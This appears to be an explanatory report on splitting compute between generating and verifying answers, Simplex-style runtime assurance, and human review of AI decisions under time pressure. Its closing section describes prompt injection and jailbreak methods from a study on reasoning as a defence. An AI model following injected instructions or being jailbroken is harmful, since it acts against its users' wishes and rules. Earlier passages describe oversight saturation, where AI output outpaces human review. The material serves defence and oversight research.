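Writing a good specification is harder for models than writing the program. The best model in *VeriContest* wrote correct code for 97.51% of problems but correct specifications for only 57.16%. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) found that stronger models wrote more specifications that the verifier could process, but how well the specifications captured the requirements did not improve as much. Serbanuta and colleagues started from specifications that experts had reviewed, so their perfect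 score doesn't measure how well models write specifications.

A program can find some errors in a specification by trying to disprove it or by running it on examples. Moalla and colleagues' system disproved a written version of the Poincaré conjecture, which mathematicians had already proved, because the version lacked a condition. An example can test whether a specification for the largest number in a list rejects 0 as the answer for 5, 3, 7, as it should. But such examples catch only the mistakes that somebody thought to test for.

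### Dividing the time between generating and checking

With a fixed amount of time, every extra check leaves less time for new proposals. Suppose the model from the earlier example takes 4 seconds to make a proposal and each check takes 1 second. The system can run either one check or two independent checks on every proposal.

| Time available | One check | Two checks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 4 proposals, 56% chance of a right answer | 3 proposals, 49% chance |
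| 120 s | 24 proposals, 83% chance | 20 proposals, 98% chance |

When time is short, a third and fourth proposal help more than a second check. The second check helps more when there is more time, because false accepts then become the limiting factor. If a wrong answer does much more harm than no answer, the second check is better even at 20 seconds, because it cuts the chance of delivering a wrong answer from 11% to 0.5%.

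*When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) measured the best way to split a computing budget between generating solutions and checking them, using Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems and a model as the checker. As the budget grows, the number of solutions should grow faster than the number of checks per solution. According to Iyengar, the fitted rule calls for about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each one when the budget grows tenfold.

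Iyengar tested whether such a rule transfers to other tasks. His alternative uses a small set of questions with known answers to measure how often the model is right and how often the judges are wrong, then calculates the best split for new questions. In these tests, a judge call used as much of the budget as generating an answer. The table shows how many percentage points each method's success rate fell below that of the best split in hindsight.

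| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| One judge call per answer | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Nine judge calls per answer | 1.69 | 3.84 |
| Rule based on *When To Solve, When To Verify* | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| Split calculated from sample questions | 0.06 | 0.02 |

On MATH-500, where the judges missed many of the same errors, one call per answer was close to optimal. On GPQA, extra calls were worth making, but nine per answer were too many. The data came from older models, so the method is more likely than the particular splits to carry over to current systems.

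When there is time for only one attempt, a check can't increase the chance of a right answer. In Iyengar's data on a software repair agent, accepting only repairs that a judge rated above 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct repairs and the agent had no time to try again. The calculated plan used no check when there was time for one attempt, a lenient check for two attempts and a stricter one for four or more. But without a check, the system also submits every wrong repair, so it should skip the check only if a wrong repair does no more harm than the fallback.

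These tests measured the budget mainly in computing effort. If a system generates its proposals in parallel, it has more time to check them before the deadline. It can also stop as soon as one passes. In Iyengar's simulations of programming tasks, stopping early achieved about the same success rate with 5% to 25% less computing.

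## How can a fast, unproven decision-maker be kept safe?

An unproven controller can run a car or an aircraft safely if a trusted backup can take over at any moment and keep the vehicle safe. Engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance. A monitor watches the controller and overrules it when necessary, so nobody has to prove beforehand that the controller is safe. The monitor only has to establish that each action leaves a safe way out, not that it is the best action available.

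### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe its parts:

- The primary controller chooses actions for performance. It may be a neural network, a complicated program or a person.
- The backup controller has a simple, trusted way of making the machine safe, such as braking in a straight line.
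- The monitor compares the machine's current and predicted states with the limits of what the backup can handle.
- The switch passes on the primary controller's action or replaces it with the backup's, and later hands control back.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) uses the analogy of a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The student may drive as long as the instructor can still intervene. An instructor who never let go of the wheel would also be safe, but would waste the student's abilities. A good switch therefore leaves the primary controller, like the student, in charge for as long as that is safe.

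The condition for safety is that the backup can still succeed from every state the machine could reach before the next check takes effect. Checking only that the machine hasn't failed yet isn't enough, because failure may already be unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't stop in time.

If the monitor confirms this condition at one check, the backup can handle whatever state the machine is in at the next check. If the condition holds again then, the primary controller continues. If it doesn't hold, or the monitor can't confirm it, the backup takes over from a state that the previous check showed it could handle. This argument doesn't depend on how the primary controller works, so engineers can retrain or replace the controller without repeating the proof.

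### A braking example

A car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and can brake at 6 m/s². It needs 20²/(2 × 6) = 33.3 m to stop. If detecting the danger and switching to the backup take half a second, the car covers another 10 m first, so the monitor has to intervene at least 43.3 m from an obstacle. For speed *v*, braking *a* and total delay *τ*,

distance needed = v·τ + v²/(2a)

This assumes the car holds its speed during the delay, but an unproven controller might accelerate. If it accelerated at 3 m/s² for half a second, the car would reach 21.5 m/s and need 48.9 m in total to stop. The safety condition covers every state the car could reach, so the monitor has to use the larger figure unless something prevents the acceleration.

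The table returns to a steady speed to show the effect of a slower monitor.

| Delay | Distance needed at 20 m/s | Highest safe speed with 50 m of clear road |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 34.3 m | 24.2 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 43.3 m | 21.7 m/s |
| 2 s | 73.3 m | 15.3 m/s |

With a two-second delay, the car has to either brake for a van 73 m ahead, even if the van is about to turn off the road, or drive more slowly all the time. Several of the language models that Lin and Wang timed took about two seconds per decision, so using one as the monitor would have roughly this effect.

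Underestimating the backup's braking also makes the monitor intervene early. If the monitor is set for braking of only 4 m/s², the switching distance at a half-second delay rises from 43.3 m to 60 m. Overestimating the braking is dangerous, because on a wet road where the brakes manage only 3 m/s², a car that switches at 43.3 m hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s.

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this caution without slowing the monitor. They calculate in advance which states several backup controllers can handle under different conditions, then combine the relevant results while the machine runs. On a wheeled robot that follows a path, each switching decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the time between control actions.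 The robot stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

### Calculating the way out in advance or while moving

A monitor can check whether the current state is in a region that engineers have already proved safe. This is quick, but for a complex machine the region may be too hard to calculate or much smaller than it could be. The monitor can instead simulate the backup from the current state. Simulation works better when the surroundings change, but it takes longer, and small errors matter more the further ahead it runs. Hobbs and colleagues describe a combination in which engineers prove a small region safe in advance and the monitor simulates only the path back to it.

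Musau and colleagues calculate every position that a one-tenth-scale racing car could reach over a short period, allowing for uncertainty in its measurements and movement. The backup takes over if any of these positions overlaps with an obstacle or with the predicted positions of another car. The prediction assumes that the other car keeps its speed and direction, so the guarantee does not cover a sudden swerve.

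### Checking each plan instead of trusting the backup

Some of the best backup controllers are themselves too complicated to prove safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, therefore check each escape plan while the system runs:

1. The primary controller proposes its next action.
2. The backup controller works out a plan that begins with this action and ends in safety.
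3. A decision module checks the plan. If the plan is permanently safe, the module stores it and carries out the first action.
4. If the plan fails, or the computing takes too long, the module carries out the next action in the last plan it stored.

Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers do, if it starts with a safe plan and the module accepts only permanently safe ones. The module is a sound checker, and running out of time reduces performance instead of safety. A module that rejected every new plan would also be safe, so they also address performance by proving that the primary controller keeps full control if its actions always leave a safe plan available, the backup always finds one, and the module accepts every safe plan.

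In a simulation with seven robots, the backup proposed paths that crossed, and the stored plan steered the robots clear of each other. In another, 12 robots swapped sides of a circle. The module rejected ten proposals, but every robot reached its target, and no two came closer than 1.724 units (the minimum allowed was 1.7). Allowing for sensor errors or outside disturbances took about 1.5 to 2 milliseconds of computing in the seven-robot case.

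The aircraft tests used a detailed model of the F-16 fighter. Groups of aircraft flew toward each other across a circle. Their backup was based on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which were meant for encounters between two aircraft.

| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with black-box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
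| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

The required separation was 1,500 feet, three times the usual limit for a near collision. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but forced much larger detours.

Computing time could be a problem for large groups of aircraft. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, and the system chose new actions every two seconds. If one processor handled all 15 aircraft in turn, it could simulate only about seven seconds of flight in those two seconds, but crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. A real system would need faster software or many processors working in parallel.

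### Filters that change an action as little as possible

A safety filter makes gradual corrections instead of switching to a backup. At every step, it chooses the permitted action *u* closest to the desired one:

minimize (u − u_desired)², subject to the safety limit

In the braking example, the margin is the distance to the obstacle minus the distance needed to stop. One possible rule lets the margin shrink by at most half its current size per second. A car at a steady 20 m/s uses up 20 m of margin each second, so the filter does not intervene until the margin falls to 40 m, at 73.3 m from the obstacle. If the car is still going at 20 m/s, the filter requires braking of at least 2 m/s² at 60 m from the obstacle and at least 4.25 m/s² at 45 m. Full braking keeps the margin constant, so a permitted action always exists.

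Simplex with a half-second delay would not intervene with the same car until 43.3 m, when it would brake as hard as possible. The filter brakes more gently but starts 30 m earlier. Letting the margin shrink faster would make the filter intervene later and more sharply.

| | Simplex | Black-box Simplex | Safety filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | The backup can always rescue the machine | A checked escape plan is always ready | The machine stays in a safe region, with the smallest permitted change to each action |
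| What engineers must prove first | The backup and the region it can handle | The checking program and the first plan | The region, and that a permitted action always exists there |
| Work at each step | A lookup or a short simulation | Making and checking a plan | Solving an optimization problem |
| If time runs out | The switch should default to the backup | The system follows the stored plan | The filter needs a separate backup |

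All three guarantees also assume an accurate model of the machine and its surroundings, including any disturbances.

The optimization is usually quick if the action affects the machine's motion linearly. Jäger and colleagues warn that it may otherwise be hard to guarantee that the calculation finishes on time. They also list rapid back-and-forth corrections as a weakness of filters, whereas Hobbs and colleagues associate this problem with switching and recommend filters for their smoothness. Both could be right, since a filter that is smooth in theory may still react to small fluctuations near the edge of the safe region.

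Another option is to mix the two controllers' actions, giving the backup more weight as danger approaches. But the actions may cancel out. If one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, averaging them sends the vehicle straight into it.

### Avoiding the ground in fighter aircraft

The F-16 has used runtime assurance since 2014, when the US Air Force began using the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). The pilot is the primary controller. Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path an automatic recovery would take and compares it with a map of the terrain. If that path would come too close to the ground, the system rolls the aircraft level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, then returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

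According to Hobbs and colleagues, the designers ranked the requirements as "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions", in that order. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots dived toward the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. The system also stays inactive during landing and refueling, and when a subsystem it depends on has failed. These limits reduce protection in some situations but keep pilots willing to use the system.

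In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn over Arizona. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, and its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. An officer at Edwards Air Force Base, which tested the system, said it could also have saved two people who died in a 2001 crash, but their jet didn't have it.

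Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the air force's fighters, reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups in 103 test flights without a failure. By 2016, more than 600 F-16s had the system. The Air Force Research Laboratory credited it with saving 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, with the most recent save in July 2020. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* gives a later count, from an executive at the manufacturer, of at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft.

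These rescues are strong evidence that the system works, because an unconscious pilot could hardly have recovered alone. They don't give a success rate, because calculating one also requires knowing how many dives the system failed to stop. The test results give only a rough limit on the failure rate. If the tests were independent and typical of real flights, 1,670 successes in a row would rule out a rate above about 0.18% with 95% confidence.

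Auto GCAS may not help if the aircraft's computers fail. Taiwan is adding the system to all its F-16Vs by the end of 2028, and lawmakers pressed for faster installation after a jet disappeared in January 2026. Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026) reports that a computer failure could have caused the crash. If that failure had affected a subsystem Auto GCAS relies on, it would not have started the automatic recovery.

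### A safe car can still fail its mission

A backup that prevents collisions may leave the vehicle unable to finish its job. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) simulated cars that had to pass certain checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and arrive without exceeding a budget. They introduced faults into the planner's commands and ran each method 108 times. Their own monitor predicts whether the car will collide and whether it can still complete its mission, and it replaces a bad command with cautious driving in the lane.

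| Monitor | Missions completed | Fallbacks per run | Computing per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0 | 0 ms |
| Mission rules, current state only | 44% | 30.3 | 0.003 ms |
| Simplex, driving safety only | 44% | 1.4 | 12.2 ms |
| Driving safety and mission, looking ahead | 73% | 5.4 | 0.08 ms |

The monitor that considered only the current state intervened far more often, but no more missions succeeded, because it usually acted too late. The test used the kinds of fault that the new monitor was built to detect, so the advantage of looking ahead may be smaller in practice. Even in this test, 27% of missions failed.

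### When there is no safe default

The main objection to runtime assurance is that many decisions have no safe default. Stopping a car in a tunnel may cause a crash, and a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air. Switching off a ventilator could kill the patient.

A backup plan can keep the vehicle moving. Aircraft can fly in circles that don't cross, and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. In the F-16 tests of Mehmood and colleagues, the first stored plan was to circle forever. Real aircraft run out of fuel, so circling only gains time for someone to find a better solution. The designers must also show that the aircraft can still land when that time is up.

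A system can also have several backups. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system for avoiding other aircraft that considers nine maneuvers. But avoiding one danger may conflict with avoiding another, for example if the only way to miss the ground is to enter forbidden airspace. When every option does some harm, somebody has to decide in advance which harm is worse. One design deals with the most critical danger first, so it may break the less important limit.

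A further problem with systems built on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as language models, is that their monitors may lack a reliable description of the situation. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes using these models to help build an explicit description of objects, distances and rules, which ordinary programs could check, rather than to control a machine directly. The models would output "unknown" when they were too uncertain. A Simplex system with a verified backup would then supervise the machine. This is a research agenda, and the hardest parts remain open. A perception error can still corrupt the description. For example, if a model misses a pedestrian, even a perfect monitor will approve a path through the pedestrian's position.

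Their proposal concerns cars, drones and other physical machines, and engineers can at least use equations to predict how these move. An agent that works entirely in software may have no equivalent of a braking distance. Suppose it is moving customer records to a new database. Stopping halfway could leave some records in neither place. The agent could save a copy first and restore it if something went wrong, but restoring it would erase any orders that had arrived in the meantime. It also couldn't take back an email it had already sent to customers.

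The condition from the braking example can still guide the design. Before each step, the monitor would check that the agent could still undo its work, and would block an irreversible step unless it had separate grounds to approve it. But some useful work can't be undone, and a list of harmful outcomes may miss an unexpected one. Designers often name a person as the backup for such cases, but that person must be able to respond while a safe way out still exists.

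## Can a person check an AI's decision in the time available?

A person can check an AI's decisions properly only if they arrive slowly enough, and many systems produce them far too fast. Suppose a system makes 5,000 decisions a day and ten people review them in eight-hour shifts. Even without breaks, the reviewers have about 58 seconds per decision to open the file, read it and record a verdict. If a proper check takes five minutes, the team can check 960 decisions a day, or 19% of the total.

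Queues make the delay longer. A reviewer who takes five minutes per item on average can handle 12 an hour. If arrivals and review times vary at random, queueing theory gives the average time from an item's arrival to its verdict as

1 / (12 − n) hours

where *n* is the average number of items arriving per hour. That is 10 minutes for 6 arrivals an hour, 30 minutes for 10 and an hour for 11. At 11 an hour, 61% of the verdicts would miss a half-hour deadline, although the average check still takes only five minutes.

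*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for when AI agents act faster than people can review their actions. It warns that this can start long before a failure and go unnoticed, because reviewers may keep approving requests by reflex.

### What a reviewer needs besides time

Reviewing a decision can also make it worse. Suppose an AI is right with probability *p*, and a reviewer corrects a share *c* of its wrong decisions but overturns a share *o* of its right ones. Review improves accuracy only if

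(1 − p)·c > p·o

If the AI is right 95% of the time and the reviewer corrects half of its mistakes, review improves accuracy only if the reviewer overturns fewer than 2.6% of the AI's correct decisions.

A reviewer needs independent information to correct mistakes. A dispatcher with the same outdated map as the routing program will approve a route over a closed bridge, but a call to a driver nearby could reveal the closure. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI coding agents. The participants tested the code and looked at its results, but none of their checks gave them the evidence to notice a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially.

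The reviewer must also be able to refuse, including by answering "I can't tell". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people were less willing to suspend judgment when they had AI advice, even when the advice was wrong. Putting money at stake made them suspend judgment more often. A form that offers only "approve" and "reject" doesn't let the reviewer suspend judgment.

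Refusing also must not take the reviewer too long. If a refusal requires half an hour of paperwork, it takes as long as 31 decisions at 58 seconds each. A reviewer with a daily quota then has a strong reason to approve doubtful cases.

### Experiments under time pressure

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) asked 316 people recruited online to choose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying a set of rules. Everyone had 20 minutes to solve as many puzzles as possible. Some participants also saw a timer counting down from 60 seconds for each puzzle, though they could take longer. Some received AI advice before answering, while others had to answer first and could then change their answer.

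The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. An acceptable medicine earned half a point, so the AI alone would have averaged 0.70. Over-reliance is the share of acceptable or wrong recommendations that participants gave as their own answer.

| Advice | Score without timer | Score with timer | Time per puzzle without timer | Time per puzzle with timer | Over-reliance without timer | Over-reliance with timer |
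|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 s | 44 s | – | – |
| Before answering | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 s | 41 s | 41% | 59% |
| After a first answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 s | 55 s | 36% | 44% |

Advice helped more under time pressure, because scores fell much further without it. But people who saw the advice first copied more of the bad recommendations. At these average speeds, a person would earn about 22 points in 20 minutes with advice first and 17 with advice second, so advice first is better for clearing a queue. Scores per puzzle did not clearly differ between the two orders, so the experiment does not show which is safer when one mistake does great harm.

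The half of participants who relied less on the AI's advice scored higher than both the AI alone and people without advice. With the timer running, the other half did no better than the AI alone. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, those who had worked with the timer kept working faster after it was gone, so a reviewer used to hurrying may not slow down for an important case.

Wrong AI advice can also mislead experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images. The experts worked alone first and saw an AI's estimates when they repeated the task two weeks later. Each round had a time limit on half of the images. The AI improved their overall performance, but in about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert whose first estimate was on the correct side of a clinical threshold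 moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate.

The time limit made the errors from these reversals larger, but it did not make the reversals more common. It also raised average reliance on the AI from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. Some reversals may have been ordinary inconsistency, because experts can give different estimates for the same image on different days.

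Researchers disagree about how consistently time pressure increases reliance on AI. *Offloading Score* (2026) calls the evidence for an increase "robust", while Rosbach and colleagues describe earlier results as mixed and cite one study that found a decrease. The effect may depend on the quality of the advice. For the master's thesis *Under Pressure* (2025), van Rossum asked 74 people to judge patterns resembling QR codes. With enough time, they tended to disagree with an AI that was right in only 60% of cases. Time pressure weakened this tendency, but it did not make them rely more on an AI that was right in 80% of cases.

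### When the advice appears

The timing of the AI's advice may explain some of the mixed results. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim et al., 2025) compares two earlier experiments. Rastogi's team showed people an AI prediction at the start, and those with more time were better at moving away from wrong predictions. Cao's team showed the advice only after people had made a first decision, and those with more time were more likely to accept it. In both experiments, people with little time tended to stay with the first answer, whether it was the AI's or their own.

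Mastrianni and colleagues then tested 35 medical providers on 12 simulated cases of injured children, with limited time to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The simulated AI was occasionally wrong. Providers made more correct decisions when it gave them both a summary of the patient's information and a recommendation than when they had no AI support. A summary alone did not clearly improve their decisions.

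The recommendation appeared only at the end of each case. In 103 of the 306 decisions for which it was correct, the provider had already moved on. Earlier advice would have reached more providers, but it might also have anchored them to the occasional wrong recommendation. The experiment did not vary the timing, so it can't show which effect is larger.

### Targeting in the 2026 war with Iran

Military targeting puts people under the same time pressure, and a mistake can kill. In the war that began on February 28, 2026, US forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps identify targets. The Pentagon said they struck more than 2,000 targets within four days, according to a Financial Times report cited in Singh's *How AI is reshaping modern warfare*. That is one target every 173 seconds. An article in War on the Rocks, a defense publication, calculates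 that a widely cited rate of 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leaves about 86 seconds per decision.

Neither figure measures how long anyone spent reviewing a target. At a rate of 1,000 targets a day, 20 teams working in parallel around the clock could have spent 29 minutes on each target. Planners may also have examined some targets long before the war. An outsider would need to know how many people took part and what they checked to calculate the review time.

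US officials say that commanders remain in charge. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones (Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, 2026). Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI tools sift data in seconds so that leaders can make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react" (Common Dreams, *Question for Hegseth*, 2026).

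The case for speed is that a target may move, and an opponent who decides faster gains an advantage. Singh cites a defense technology expert who said that approvals used to take hours or days because planners printed documents and waited for senior commanders. If AI shortens the search through drone footage, people could in principle spend more of the available time on judgment. The War on the Rocks article proposes that AI also help with that judgment by challenging each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds.

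Critics doubt that people will use the time AI saves to exercise judgment. Experts cited by Singh warn that AI may generate more possible targets than people can verify. The War on the Rocks article supports redesigning oversight instead of abandoning AI, but it also accepts that questioning the system's reasoning could use up the time the system saves. Software that ranks the options may also determine which ones a commander sees. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) reported in June on a tool intended to speed up this part of the process, which could increase the pressure further.

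On September 16, 2026, witnesses told Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their objection is compatible with Hegseth's statement, because a commander can formally make every decision without having the time or evidence to find a mistake. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) set out what lawmakers should ask defense officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians.

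The best-known mistake of the war was a US strike on an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. It killed at least 168 children, according to Iranian state media cited by Lyngaas, or at least 175 people, most of them children, according to Common Dreams. The available evidence does not show whether AI played any part. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran*, from the Iranian news agency Mehr News, quotes a senator as saying that there was no reason to believe AI was involved in targeting, but that she needed to know for certain.

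Common Dreams cites a New York Times report that attributed the strike on the school to a targeting mistake during attacks on an adjacent military base. The school building had once been part of that base. If the target list still showed it that way, a reviewer using only the list would probably have approved the strike, with or without AI. Recent images of the site would have helped the reviewer more than extra time with the old information.

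### Code review at one company

Software companies keep detailed records of reviews, so researchers can measure how people respond to a rising workload. A developer usually submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before merging it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. The table shows what had changed by April 2026.

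| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer rose by a factor of 2.09 among the 564 developers with at least three active months. AI probably did not cause all of this increase. The main estimate of AI's effect, which compares developers within the same month, is a factor of 1.46.

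The number of pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers rose by a factor of only 1.5, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. People reviewed more pull requests than before, but the number with no human review grew much faster. For every 100 pull requests at the start, about 11 had no human review. Later, a period of the same length produced 310, of which about 99 had none.

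The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had little capacity for more detailed work. But a reviewer can read a change carefully and still approve it without a comment. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer than comparable changes to go from first human review to merging, so people were not simply approving them without checking.

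He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, despite the six-point fall. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly. This is evidence against a sudden increase in serious defects, because developers would probably have noticed many of them and removed the faulty code. In the 7 or 14 days after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

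But the revert rate can stay flat while the share of changes with defects rises. Suppose 5% of changes contain a serious defect and developers find and reverse 40% of those, or 2% of all changes. If the defect rate rises to 8% but developers find only 25% of the defects, they still reverse 2%, while the share of changes with an undetected defect doubles from 3% to 6%. A security hole may go unnoticed for months, and developers may patch a fault instead of reversing the whole change. Code that is hard to maintain may never cause a revert.

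Even at a constant defect rate, 3.1 times as many changes bring 3.1 times as many defects into the code, so He and colleagues don't rule out long-term harm to quality. Their evidence comes from a single company that doesn't limit its spending on AI tools, so other companies may see smaller gains in output.

Broader data show less human review of AI-assisted code in some groups, but not in all. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organizations and found that the human review rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-assisted pull requests than for others. The gap disappeared when the data were weighted by contributor, so a few very active contributors may explain it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that when people wrote pull requests with AI, open-source projects closed most of them without an explicit review.

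### Using limited attention well

Researchers have directly tested forced delays and better displays, but the case for sampling, triage and limits set in advance depends more on calculation and practical experience.

Making people answer before they see the advice is one way to force a delay. In the experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, this reduced over-reliance under time pressure, but it added 14 seconds per puzzle and did not clearly improve the average score. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles, people who tended to over-rely scored 70% when they answered before seeing the advice and 55% when they saw the advice first. Others gained little from the delay. This suggests that a system could delay advice only on hard cases and only for people who tend to over-rely, if the deadline allows it.

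Better displays have a weaker record. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display that set out a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations changed how much people relied on an AI without changing people's overall accuracy. People were best at telling the AI's right predictions from its wrong ones when they saw no explanation. The time a good display saves can still matter when decisions are waiting for review, but designers should measure how many errors reviewers catch rather than how confident they feel.

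Triage gives reviewers fewer decisions to check and more time for each. Suppose 100 of the 5,000 daily decisions are wrong, and the ten reviewers catch 30 of those errors when they check everything. If they check only the 500 decisions that the system ranks as riskiest, they have 9.6 minutes for each and might catch 90% of the errors in that group. They would then catch 72 errors if the group contains 80, but only 18 if it contains 20, which is fewer than the 30 they catch by checking everything.

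The quality of the ranking therefore matters as much as the AI's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test called READY in which the accuracy of two systems without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Reaching 76% reliability required people to review 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's. The ten reviewers would then have 147 seconds per item with the first system and 195 with the second. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) found that referring every action to a person can be less safe than referring fewer, though this result comes from a model of a tiring reviewer, not a test with people.

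Random sampling can reveal errors that a risk ranking misses, but it stops few of them. The same team could spend 16 minutes checking each of 300 randomly chosen decisions. If 1% of decisions are wrong, the sample has a 95% chance of containing at least one error. On average it would contain 3 of the day's 50 errors, and the other 47 would take effect. Sampling is therefore better for estimating the error rate than for catching each mistake.

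A manager can also use planted errors to test the reviewers, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, they probably catch between 50% and 70% of errors overall, or at least of errors of that kind. The paper also recommends watching for reviews that become shorter while the approval rate stays the same. These checks can show that reviewers' attention is failing before a real mistake does harm.

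People can set limits on an AI's decisions in advance, when no decisions are waiting for review. The War on the Rocks article gives the example of automated air defenses, which can fire without further approval, but only within narrow limits that people have already set. He and colleagues similarly recommend deciding beforehand which code changes may skip human review. Reviewers then spend no time on those cases when they arise, but people must anticipate which cases are safe and how they might add up. For example, if a shop let an AI approve refunds of up to $50 and it wrongly approved 5,000 in a day, the shop would lose up to $250,000 without any single refund breaking the limit. The shop would therefore also need a limit on the daily total.

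## How do attackers exploit thinking time and deadlines?

An attacker can exploit a system that thinks too little to notice manipulation, or make a system think so long that it misses its deadline. These problems are linked because the extra reasoning that helps a model recognize a trick also takes time.

### Reasoning as a defense

Many attacks on language models work through the text a model reads. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material such as a web page or an email, hoping the model will follow them instead of the user's. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and words a request so that the model breaks its own rules.

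Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether longer reasoning makes such attacks fail. They varied how much OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned, without training them against the attacks. In the simplest tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker wanted a particular wrong answer, such as 42 or the right answer plus one. The attacks included:

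- filling the passage with many examples of the wrong behavior
- having another language model make up to 25 attempts and learn from each failure
- using access to the model's internals to adjust the numbers that represent the attacker's text

For a given amount of attacker effort, the attacks' success rate usually fell toward zero as the model reasoned for longer. More effort raised it again, so reasoning made the attacks harder but not impossible. Success sometimes rose at first, as when the attacker wanted the model to give seven times the right answer and the model needed some reasoning to do the multiplication. Instructions planted in web pages also failed completely in most settings once the model reasoned for long enough.

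Forty human testers also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules, without knowing how much reasoning the model was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest. Prompts that had worked at other levels succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

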